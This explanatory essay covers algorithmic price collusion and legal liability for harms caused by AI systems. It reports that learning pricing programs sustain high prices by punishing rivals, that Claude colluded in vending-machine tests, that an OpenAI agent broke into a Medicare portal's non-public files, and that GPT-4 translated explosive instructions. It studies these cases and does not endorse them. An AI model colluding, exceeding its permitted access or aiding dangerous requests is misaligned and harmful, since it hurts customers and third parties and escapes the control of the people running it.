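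| Training its models | Use other owners' data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local markets | Detect no geographic pattern finer than a whole state |
| Limits on daily price changes | Allow cuts as large as the increases |
| Automatic acceptance | Make each landlord set its own limits first |
| Overriding a recommendation | Put no obstacles in the way and offer no reward for accepting |
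| Meetings of users | Hold no discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on non-public data |

The distinction between recommending and training matters because a model can carry information from its training data into its later recommendations. If RealPage had only stopped looking up rivals' current rents, a model trained on last month's leases could still have supplied much the same information. The 12-month rule makes that information stale. If a building has too little history of its own and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data from outside the metropolitan area until the building has two years of data.

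If software may raise a rent by 5 percent a day but cut it by only 1 percent, rents will rise faster than they fall, whatever data the software uses. RealPage must now let landlords choose the daily limit, but the percentage must be the same for increases and decreases. It also may not recommend leaving flats empty by lowering the target number of leases, except to round that target to a whole number.

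These terms should make the software's recommendations more independent, but they do not limit how high rents may go. They also let RealPage keep using public data, such as the asking rents that a competitor posts on its website. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to charge prices above the competitive level using only public prices.

The renters' own cases produced more money. *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, Angeion Group's official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented flats covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing. Strupp reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026, ending these renters' claims against the landlords and the company that settled.

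The sum is small compared with the estimated harm. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination cost renters about $1.5 billion in 2019. At that rate, the total for the seven years the settlement covers would be more than $10 billion, and the fund would repay about 3 percent of it. Plaintiffs settle for less than their losses partly because they might lose at trial, and here the renters would have had to prove an agreement.

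Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, DC, may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents covered by the private deals. LivCor, a large landlord owned by Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

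Two ticket buyers have also made the argument about pooled data in a lawsuit against airlines. They claim that Delta, United, American and other airlines kept fares high by sharing dynamic pricing information through a common data hub, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

### Two programs that never meet

Suppose two competing firms each train a pricing program. They use different vendors and share no data, and their managers have never spoken. Each program sees only the other firm's public prices. After some months, both firms charge 20 percent more than the competitive price, which is roughly what the programs of Calvano and colleagues did.

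Customers who sued under Section 1 could show parallel conduct, because both prices rose. They could also show a motive, because both firms earn more, and argue that each firm acts against its interests, because it would earn more in any one period by undercutting the other. But courts discount these two plus factors when a market has few sellers. There are no meetings, assurances or confidential data to support the third, and the firms have no common vendor that could be a hub. A judge would almost certainly dismiss the case.

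The result would probably be the same even if both managers noticed the high prices and tolerated them. The Ninth Circuit restates the rule that firms may consciously follow what they see their competitors do, as long as they do not agree to do so. Two managers who each privately welcome the same outcome have not made a commitment to each other.

Small changes to the example could create an agreement. If the managers agreed over lunch to install programs known to raise prices, that would count even if they never mentioned a price. If the programs were language models and one emailed the other to propose a minimum price, as in the vending-machine tests, the customers would have written evidence of an exchange of assurances. They would still have to persuade a court to treat the emails as the firms' own, a question closely related to liability outside competition law.

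Research on learned collusion helps defendants as well as plaintiffs. Before the simulations, an economist might have testified that prices so far above the competitive level were hard to explain without some contact between the firms. Defendants can now reply that programs reach such prices on their own. As support for that claim grows, high prices become weaker evidence of an agreement.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition", does not require an agreement. The Commission relied on it in its case over Amazon's pricing algorithm. But in 1984 an appeals court rejected the Commission's attempt to use Section 5 against four makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business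 reason. A firm that installed a program to maximise its own profit has an obvious business reason, so the Commission would have its best argument against firms that kept the program after learning what it did.

### New state statutes

State legislatures have begun to regulate pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, adds two prohibitions to the state's main competition law. Both concern a "common pricing algorithm", which the statute defines as a methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price.

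The first prohibition applies to anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a "contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" to restrain trade. Since conspiracies to restrain trade were already illegal in California, this mainly confirms that using software is no defense. The second applies to anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm and "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price". It does not require an agreement between competitors, so it could reach a vendor that punishes its customers for overriding its recommendations. The statute doesn't define coercion, and Cendyn's alleged practice of scoring hotels on their overrides would be a good test of how much pressure counts as coercion.

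AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs under California's competition law need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. They no longer have to allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action", which some federal judges have in effect demanded. This may be the statute's most important part, because the disputes in Las Vegas and Atlantic City were both about what a complaint must contain.

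New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but is broader within that market. It prohibits anyone from "knowingly or with reckless disregard" helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating software with a "coordinating function". Software has that function if it collects information such as rents or vacancies from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. The law also covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations, in effect without requiring separate proof of an agreement between them. Unlike the main restrictions in the RealPage settlement, the definition of a coordinating function is not limited to confidential data.

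Neither statute applies well to two programs that have no contact with each other. New York's applies only to services that gather information from several landlords and advise them, whereas here each program advises only its own firm.

California's definition of a common pricing algorithm is broader. "Competitor data" could include public prices, and two firms that independently download the same free pricing program might both be using one "methodology". In that case, the duopoly studied by Calvano and colleagues, in which both firms use copies of one algorithm, would contain a common pricing algorithm. But the firms would still not be liable unless they had conspired or one had coerced somebody. A program puts pressure on a rival when it responds to the rival's price cut with its own, and a lawyer might argue that this is coercion. A court would probably disagree, because competition law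 is meant to encourage price-cutting.

### Concerted practices and collective dominance in Europe

The European Union's rules look broader, because Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination between firms that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". An authority must prove that the firms concerted with each other, that they then behaved accordingly in the market, and that the first led to the second.

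In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court explained what concerting means. Every firm must decide its own policy independently, so it may not have direct or indirect contact with competitors that reveals its plans or influences theirs. But firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do and are expected to do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the Court added that parallel prices prove concerting only if nothing else can plausibly explain them.

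Competitors can be in indirect contact through software. In *Eturas*, decided in 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told agencies in a message that it would cap their online discounts at 3 percent, then changed the system to apply the cap. The EU Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting the cap. Receiving the message was not enough to prove knowledge. Because silence can count as participation, an agreement among competitors is easier to establish under EU law than in the US.

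Two separate learning programs would probably still fall outside the prohibition. Their only channel is their public prices, and the Court allows firms to adapt to a rival's public prices. An authority could argue that a price cut in response to undercutting is a signal, and so a form of indirect contact. But every price change gives competitors some information, so accepting this argument would leave firms little right to adapt. The wood-pulp rule is another obstacle, because independent learning is a plausible explanation for the prices.

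Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more" firms and does not require contact between them, so several independent firms can hold such a position together if they behave as one. The European Commission's new guidelines on this article, issued in September (2026), define market power as the ability to profitably keep prices above competitive levels for a period of time. A large and lasting market share, particularly one of 50 percent or more, is normally evidence of dominance, while a share below 40 percent is usually evidence against it. The guidelines add that customers are less likely to have enough bargaining power to restrain a dominant firm if they are numerous and dispersed, as petrol buyers are.

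The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that the guidelines also discuss algorithms as a possible basis for collective dominance. It says the Commission accepts that it has rarely used Article 102 against firms that coordinate only tacitly, but says that such cases may be warranted and that the spread of algorithms could lead to more of them. To coordinate this way, firms need a common price to settle on, a way to see whether others keep to it and a credible deterrent to departing from it. Rivals and customers must also be too weak to upset the arrangement. Algorithms can supply the common price and reveal departures from it.

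Two firms with learning programs could meet most of these conditions. The firms may together make all the sales in the market, and each program sees the other's price at once. Deterrence is the difficult condition, because researchers still dispute whether the programs' learned reactions make undercutting unprofitable. The legal question would therefore depend on the same evidence as the economic one. If high prices last only because neither program has discovered that it could undercut the other, the firms may not be collectively dominant.

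Dominance is also not illegal unless the firms abuse it. The guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* describes as behaviour that excludes competitors from the market. Two programs that keep prices high do not exclude competitors, and if anything the high prices attract new ones.

A different part of Article 102 prohibits "unfair" prices, and the Court has long held that a price can be unfair if it is excessive in relation to the product's value. In a 2017 case about music royalties in Latvia, the Court set no minimum percentage but required the price to be significantly and persistently above comparable prices. A price 20 percent above the competitive level would be a doubtful case, particularly since nobody outside a simulation knows the competitive price exactly. But this is the only one of these EU rules that could apply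 to the two firms if they had no contact, made no agreement and excluded no rival.

### Harrington's proposal

Joseph Harrington, whose definition of collusion Calvano and colleagues adopted, proposed changing what the law prohibits. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he argues that the harm comes from reward-punishment strategies, which courts cannot observe when people set prices because the strategies exist only in their heads. Courts therefore look for the conversations that usually accompany them. A pricing program's strategy, however, is stored in a computer, where an investigator can read or test it.

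Harrington therefore proposes a per se ban on certain pricing algorithms. A firm would be liable for using a program with a prohibited property, such as a reward-punishment scheme that supports high prices, even if it had communicated with no one. The ban would cover the two firms whose programs never communicate. It would also answer Turner's objection that a court can't order a manager to stop anticipating rivals' reactions, because a court can order a firm to stop running a program that reacts in a specified way.

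Harrington suggests that economists draw up the list of prohibited properties by simulating markets with learning programs, comparing those that reach high prices with those that stay competitive, and looking for properties that only the first group has. They would then test what happens when such properties are banned. A useful ban has to cover most of the harmful programs and very few of the harmless ones.

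That second requirement is hard to meet when harmful programs are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the pricing programs in use sustain high prices by punishing rivals, and that a test detects 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the rest. Of every 1,000 programs, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. About two thirds of the accused firms would be innocent, and under a per se rule they could not defend themselves by showing that their prices did no harm.

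Wrong accusations are likely because punishment can look like ordinary competition. A seller that lowers its price after a rival does may be trying to deter further cuts or only to keep its customers. Even a seller that considers only the current round matches part of a rival's price cut. If firms feared that quick price cuts would look like punishment, some might program their software to respond slowly or not at all, which would leave prices higher.

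A ban on punishment would also miss programs that reach high prices without it, such as those of Banchio and Mantegazza or the simple pricing formulas that Brown and MacKay studied. Lawmakers could extend the ban to these programs, but each extension would ban more of the software that honest firms use.

The strongest objection is that a program may have the prohibited property only when paired with certain rivals. In the rematching experiments, the same table of prices could be part of a costly arrangement with one rival and nearly harmless with another. A regulator who tested the program alone, or against a standard opponent, might therefore clear it. Testing it against its actual rival would require both firms' programs, and a firm could then become liable because a competitor updated its own software.

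Harrington's rule also raises a question of fairness. A petrol station manager who checks the station across the road every hour and matches its price cuts is acting legally, even if both managers understand that this keeps prices up. Under the rule, the station's owner could break the law by giving the same job to a program. Harrington can answer that the law tolerates the manager's strategy only because nobody can prove or forbid it, so there is no reason to extend the tolerance to a strategy that an investigator can inspect. This answer is good for a rule that a programmer wrote, but weaker for a table of learned values or a neural network, which an investigator can open without being able to tell what strategy it contains.

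## Intent and liability when no one planned the harm

Customers who cannot prove an agreement between two firms might turn from competition law to the ordinary law of liability, which decides who must pay for harm. A firm with a learning program could answer them with a short argument:

1. Liability requires intent.
2. No human intended the harm.
3. Software cannot intend anything.
4. Therefore nobody is liable.

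The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But most civil claims do not require intent, people often know more than "nobody intended it" suggests, and whether software can intend anything depends on what intention means. Customers who pay high prices that programs have learned to charge may still lose in court, though for a reason outside that argument.

### Liability without intent

Suppose a chain of petrol stations licenses a learning pricing program from a vendor, which built it around another developer's algorithm. A rival chain uses a different program. Within a year both chains charge 20 percent more than the competitive price, although nobody at either company asked for this.

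Negligence is liability for carelessness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as well as for their wilful acts. Under a test from the US judge Learned Hand, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a yearly check of the program costs $20,000 and would remove a 30 percent chance that customers lose $500,000, the expected loss is $150,000, so the chain should pay for the check. But the customers would probably still lose a negligence case, because courts rarely allow such claims for purely financial losses and a seller owes its customers no general duty to charge a low price.

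Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It applies only if an employee has committed a wrong. A human manager who watched the rival's prices and matched every cut would have committed no wrong, so the chain would not be vicariously liable.

The legal position changes if the agent is a language model that emails the rival to propose a minimum price. In a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels, a US appeals court held the company responsible for an employee's antitrust violation even though the employee had disobeyed instructions. A program is not an employee, but contract law already lets programs bind their owners. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract "even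 if no individual was aware of" what they did. A court that accepts this for an ordinary sale would need a good reason to treat an emailed price-fixing deal differently.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. To decide whether a design is defective, US courts often weigh its risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer design was practical. A safer design may exist for pricing programs, because programs that also learn from prices they did not charge reached competitive prices in simulations. But that design earns the petrol chain less, so the vendor would argue that it is less useful. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so drivers who paid too much for petrol would have trouble using it.

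Strict liability requires neither intent nor carelessness, and courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. If the chains had to compensate customers for all their losses from high prices, those prices would be unprofitable, because customers lose more than the sellers gain. Unlike negligence, strict liability also gives a careful firm a reason to consider whether to use such a program at all. But a court would have to work out the competitive price, and a chain with unusually high costs might have to pay for harm it didn't cause.

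Lack of intent does not defeat any of these claims. The customers' main problem is that the law usually does not treat charging a high price as a wrong, even though the customers lose money. A legislature could make intent matter more. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would excuse developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish safety and transparency documents. The bill went back to a Senate committee in May 2026.

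### What the managers knew

Criminal law and some civil claims, such as fraud, depend on the defendant's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adapted, distinguishes four mental states. Ashton (2021) ranks them by how much blame each carries in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

| State of mind | Test | A manager at the petrol chain |
|---|---|---|
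| Purpose | It is the person's conscious aim to cause the result | Buys the program because it keeps rivals' prices high |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only profit, but has seen tests in which prices rose every time |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read that such programs often raise prices, and never checks |
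| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never asks what the program might do |

"No human intended the harm" normally means only that causing it was no one's purpose. Ashton gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance, not wanting the passengers to die but knowing that they will if the bomb explodes. English law can treat such deaths as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. A manager who tolerates high prices may therefore have acted knowingly or recklessly, depending on how certain the result was, while one who did not foresee a foreseeable result is at most negligent. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the facts, as knowledge. This could apply to a manager who tells the vendor not to send its test results.

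Automation can also turn a tiny chance of harm into a large one through repetition, as Ashton points out. If a program has a 0.5 percent chance of raising prices in one local market, a company that runs it in 1,000 independent markets has a 99.3 percent chance of raising them in at least one. The company then knows that some customers will almost certainly pay too much, though not which ones.

It also matters at what point a person's knowledge is assessed. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. A programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a fallback for when market data was unavailable. Ashton explains that the court asked what the programmer had known when writing the program because the program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output.

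Judging liability by what the programmer knew when writing the program would excuse almost everyone involved in learned pricing, because a person who writes a Q-learning program does not know what prices it will reach. A trained program with a frozen policy is deterministic, but nobody wrote its prices. It makes more sense to look at each later decision to keep the program running, when managers can see their own margins.

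### Whether a program can intend

Grondin and colleagues point out that a program's prices can resemble collusion even if the program neither intends to collude nor understands what collusion is. If intention requires understanding, a program that is only a table of numbers cannot intend to collude. Several researchers have instead defined intention by what would make an agent act differently, a definition that a program can meet without being conscious.

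In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a practical test. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He would still have started the fire if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

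The test has a clear result for an ideal pricing program in the standard duopoly. Suppose the program's rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925 and permanently punishes any undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping to that price is worth 6.75 to the program and undercutting is worth 4.65, so the program keeps to it. If the rival were instead guaranteed to charge 1.925 whatever the program did, undercutting in every period would earn 0.412 a period, which is worth 0.412/0.05, or about 8.2. The program would then undercut, which shows that it had charged the high price in order to keep its rival's price high.

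Under the same test, the program did not intend the customers' loss, which, like Alice's car, is a side effect. Even if customers were guaranteed to lose just as much after a price cut, the cut would be no more profitable, because the program's reward does not include customers' losses.

That answer depends on how one describes the loss. Most of what customers lose at the monopoly price is money they pay the sellers, and the program charges that price to get the money. If paying the money and losing it are treated as one event, most of the loss is intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a philosophical puzzle where a runaway trolley will stop only if it hits a man. Whether the person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death depends on whether the model treats the collision and the death as separate events.

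The test also leaves out oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are practically certain. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds these side effects to definitions of this kind. Under the extended definition, a program that could predict its customers' loss would obliquely intend it.

These definitions fit real pricing programs less well than they fit the ideal one. Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version, which avoids looking inside an agent. An observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user mentioned a banana first, but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple.

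A Q-learning program with a frozen policy would fail this test for a trivial reason. If a researcher holds the rival's price at its usual level, the program sees the same state as before and charges the same price, so it appears to intend nothing. A program that is still learning may discover that it can undercut the rival, and then it appears to have intended to keep the rival's price high. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention for agents that always adapt optimally, but most of the pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited did not behave optimally even in their usual market.

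Language models adapt more readily, but telling one that an outcome is already fixed can also change how it understands the situation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, although a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user the recipe. Similarly, telling a language-model seller that its rival will never cut prices might change how it understands its task.

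Ashton's own definition is closer to the law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action could cause it, and aims at it. A Q-learning program observes its rival's price but not its customers' losses, so under this definition it cannot intend those losses. It may not even intend to influence its rival's price, because its table contains estimated profits, not predictions of the rival's actions. Ashton acknowledges this difficulty with programs that have no explicit model of the world.

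Ashton's definition is too broad in another respect, because it lets an observer infer an aim when the agent passed up alternatives that were less likely to cause the result. Any seller that charges more than its lowest possible price has passed up an alternative that would cost customers less. A language-model seller that understood this would therefore count as intending its customers' loss at almost any price.

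Even a good definition of intent in programs would not make the owner guilty. In English law, someone who helps or encourages a crime is guilty only if another person commits it, and a program cannot commit one. Ashton suggests a more modest use, as evidence about the owner. A firm will find it harder to plead ignorance if it could have run a standard test that would have shown its program aimed to keep a rival's price high.

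### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have discussed a moral version of the argument for two decades. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker and operator of a learning machine often cannot do this, because its behaviour depends on what it learns in use. As a result, there may be nobody responsible for the harm it does.

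Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmer for decisions that go beyond the programming, or an officer who could not control those decisions. Punishing the weapon makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Critics reply that relying on an unpredictable machine is a choice. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground cannot excuse a bite by saying nobody could have predicted it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people's ways of holding each other responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with learning machines. In 2016, John Danaher identified a narrower problem, which he called a "retribution gap". People who have been harmed often want somebody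 to punish, and with a machine there may be nobody who deserves it.

For learned pricing, Danaher's version is the most convincing. Before anyone knew that programs could learn to keep prices high, a firm could have used one without deserving any blame. But compensation does not require blame, since a firm that was overpaid can return the money. A firm that deploys such a program today also can't plead ignorance, because research has shown the risk.

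In a paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a more practical gap. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom courts could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable person in that role. This is a serious problem for an agent released anonymously on the internet, but not for a petrol chain's pricing program, because courts can identify who receives the money.

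### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin accept that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They propose that the law treat a program as a risky agent and apply objective standards to the people who design and use it, instead of requiring proof of the program's intent. An objective standard compares what those people did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they actually thought.

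When a legal rule requires intent, the proposal would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people behind the program would be liable if they did not act reasonably. Replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care anyone owes, so stricter duties would stay as they are. For example, a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

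One argument against requiring proof of a program's mental state is that the law looks at people's actual thoughts mainly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof of a culpable state of mind in prosecutions for threats, because people who fear a legal mistake may censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

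New York's law on rent-setting software covers landlords who act knowingly or recklessly. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a landlord would also be liable for failing to take reasonable care to find out how the software worked. That would be a significant change for small landlords, who know the least about the software they are buying.

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where the harm is already a legal wrong. In pricing, their rule that AI users must not be held to a lower standard can help the defendant. A human manager may lawfully match a rival's price cuts, so a firm that gives this job to a program has not escaped any duty. Customers also gain little from a presumption that both programs intend high prices, because two separate intentions do not make an agreement.

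The argument about liberty also leaves out the humans who use the programs. Ashton notes that some claims over economic harm require a high level of intent so that ordinary business practices stay legal. If firms had to pay for every foreseeable loss that their software caused a competitor, they might stop cutting prices. Ashton also says that a 1961 English ruling, which presumed that people intend the natural consequences of their acts, blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, and that the law soon changed back. This problem matters less for compensation than for criminal punishment, where the presumption would be hard to defend.

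In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would give the program's own behaviour a larger role. They point to experiments in which AI agents persist in goals and form strategies of their own, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. They would not make the agent a legal person. Their approach could distinguish an agent that repeatedly emails its rivals about minimum prices from one whose prices drift upwards by accident, whereas a foreseeability test might treat the two alike.

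*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing such harm earlier by having developers design agents to obey the law. This could stop the emails, but it would not stop two programs from separately reaching high prices, because they break no law.

### Developer, vendor and deploying firm

Objective standards still leave open who has to meet them. The petrol chain's program involves three companies, which differ in what they know and what they can change:

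| | Developer of the algorithm or model | Vendor of the pricing tool | Petrol chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | General behaviour, but not this market | Results across many customers | Its own margins and its rivals' prices |
| Control | Training and built-in limits | Data, permitted prices and speed of reaction | The goal, price caps and the off switch |
| Benefit | Fees, mostly unrelated to petrol prices | Subscriptions, which grow if the tool is profitable | The extra profit |
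| Ability to pay | Large for a leading AI company, small for a volunteer project | Often small | Has received the extra profit |

The petrol chain is the natural first defendant, because it receives the customers' money and can switch the program off. It could then seek a contribution from the vendor or developer. The vendor deserves more of the blame if it serves both chains or advertises that its product prevents price wars, since it then knows something that neither chain could learn on its own.

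The developer's share of responsibility depends on the technology. Anyone can take the Q-learning formula from a textbook, and its inventor has no influence over how a petrol chain uses it. A language model's behaviour, however, depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In the vending-machine tests, Claude colluded in one version but not in the next, although its goal stayed the same, and a merchant could not have made that change.

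Contracts can undo any allocation of liability. A powerful developer may require its customers to cover its legal costs, which leaves a petrol chain paying for behaviour that only retraining could fix. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and void such contracts. The people who suffer the harm take no part in these contracts, and they may receive nothing if the developer shifts its liability to a vendor with no money. This weakens the argument that companies should be free to share the cost as they like because they know best which of them can prevent harm cheaply.

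### Harm that needs two programs

The petrol chains' prices rose because of how two programs interacted, so each chain can blame the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure individual blame. They take the increase in the probability of harm compared with an alternative action, and reduce it if the alternative would have been costly:

blameworthiness = (probability of harm − probability under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

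The number N, which must exceed the highest possible cost, determines how much cost counts as an excuse. Suppose two learning programs reach high prices 80 percent of the time, and one alone never does. If a chain believes there is a 30 percent chance that its rival uses a learning program, adopting one raises the probability of harm by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If a harmless program would cost the chain $20,000 more and N is $100,000, its blameworthiness is 0.24 × (1 − 20,000/100,000), or about 0.19. If the chain knows that its rival already uses a learning program, its blameworthiness rises to 0.64.

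The probability used to judge the chain can differ from the one it had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading its warning, and they judge the doctor by the probability he or she would have assigned after reading it. A petrol chain that ignored the research on learned pricing would be judged the same way, which brings the measure close to negligence.

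Blame is harder to assign in larger groups. In another of their examples, many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses. Each can say that the others would have ruined it anyway, so individual blame is low, although together they could easily have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame using an earlier measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, which equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have to act differently before one person's choice became decisive. If ten petrol stations use learning programs and prices stay high only when at least eight do, then k is 2 and each station's responsibility is 1/3. If there are only two stations and high prices require both to use the program, k is 0 and each is fully responsible.

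The law often reaches a similar result for physical injuries. If two careless drivers together cause one injury, a court may let the victim recover full damages from either of them. But each driver must have done something wrong, whereas a pricing program can pass every test on its own and still keep prices high when it competes with a particular rival. Anderson argues more generally that a group of agents can have dangerous properties that none of its members has.

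Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would allow courts to hold every company in an AI model's value chain liable for all of the harm. That covers the developer, vendor and petrol chain, but not the rival petrol chain, which has its own suppliers. The law could better address this situation by requiring each petrol chain to act when its margins show that prices have risen but costs have not. The chain could correct its own program without waiting for its rival, but this would reduce its profit, so it is unlikely to act unless the law gives it a reason.

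### Statutes and bills

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has been in force since January 2026.

The statute removes the defence that "the program did it", but it does not create a new claim, so the petrol customers would still have to show that a high price wronged them. Defendants may also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. For example, a petrol chain can argue that it had no way of knowing what the program would do. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, defendants can also point to the fault of other companies, which would let the developer, vendor and chain blame one another.

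The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable. In some circumstances, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove it.

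This almost fully answers the argument that nobody is liable for an unintended injury. It does not help people who paid too much for petrol, because the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm that occurs during testing.

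In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make the companies that train AI models liable for the models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer. Liability would therefore not require intent. This rule would fit a case in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, but it is less clear that charging a high price counts as an action against the customer.

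Other federal proposals divide liability differently:

- The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and failures to warn. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it also defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates the product, including the developer.
- The Trump America AI Act, another discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
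- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

None of these proposals is law.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia provides a test case for harms other than high prices. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

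OpenAI could be liable even if nobody there told the agent to break in. Under the definition of Ward and colleagues, the agent probably did intend to reach the files, since it would presumably have had no reason to break in if it could have had the same information another way. The agent's intent says little about OpenAI's guilt, and a criminal case against its staff would need evidence of what they knew. A civil claim for negligence would instead depend on whether a reasonable company would have restricted the agent's internet access or noticed the intrusion sooner.

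The case is easier than learned pricing because unauthorised access to a computer is already a recognised wrong, and the harm did not require a second company's agent. If OpenAI was running the agent for its own research, it was the developer, vendor and deploying firm, so it could not shift the blame to another company in the supply chain.

Compensation might still achieve little. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. A company that pays only for the damage it causes would owe little for such an intrusion, even if the next one could be far worse. The EU directive would not cover a similar case in Europe, because it compensates individuals, not government agencies.

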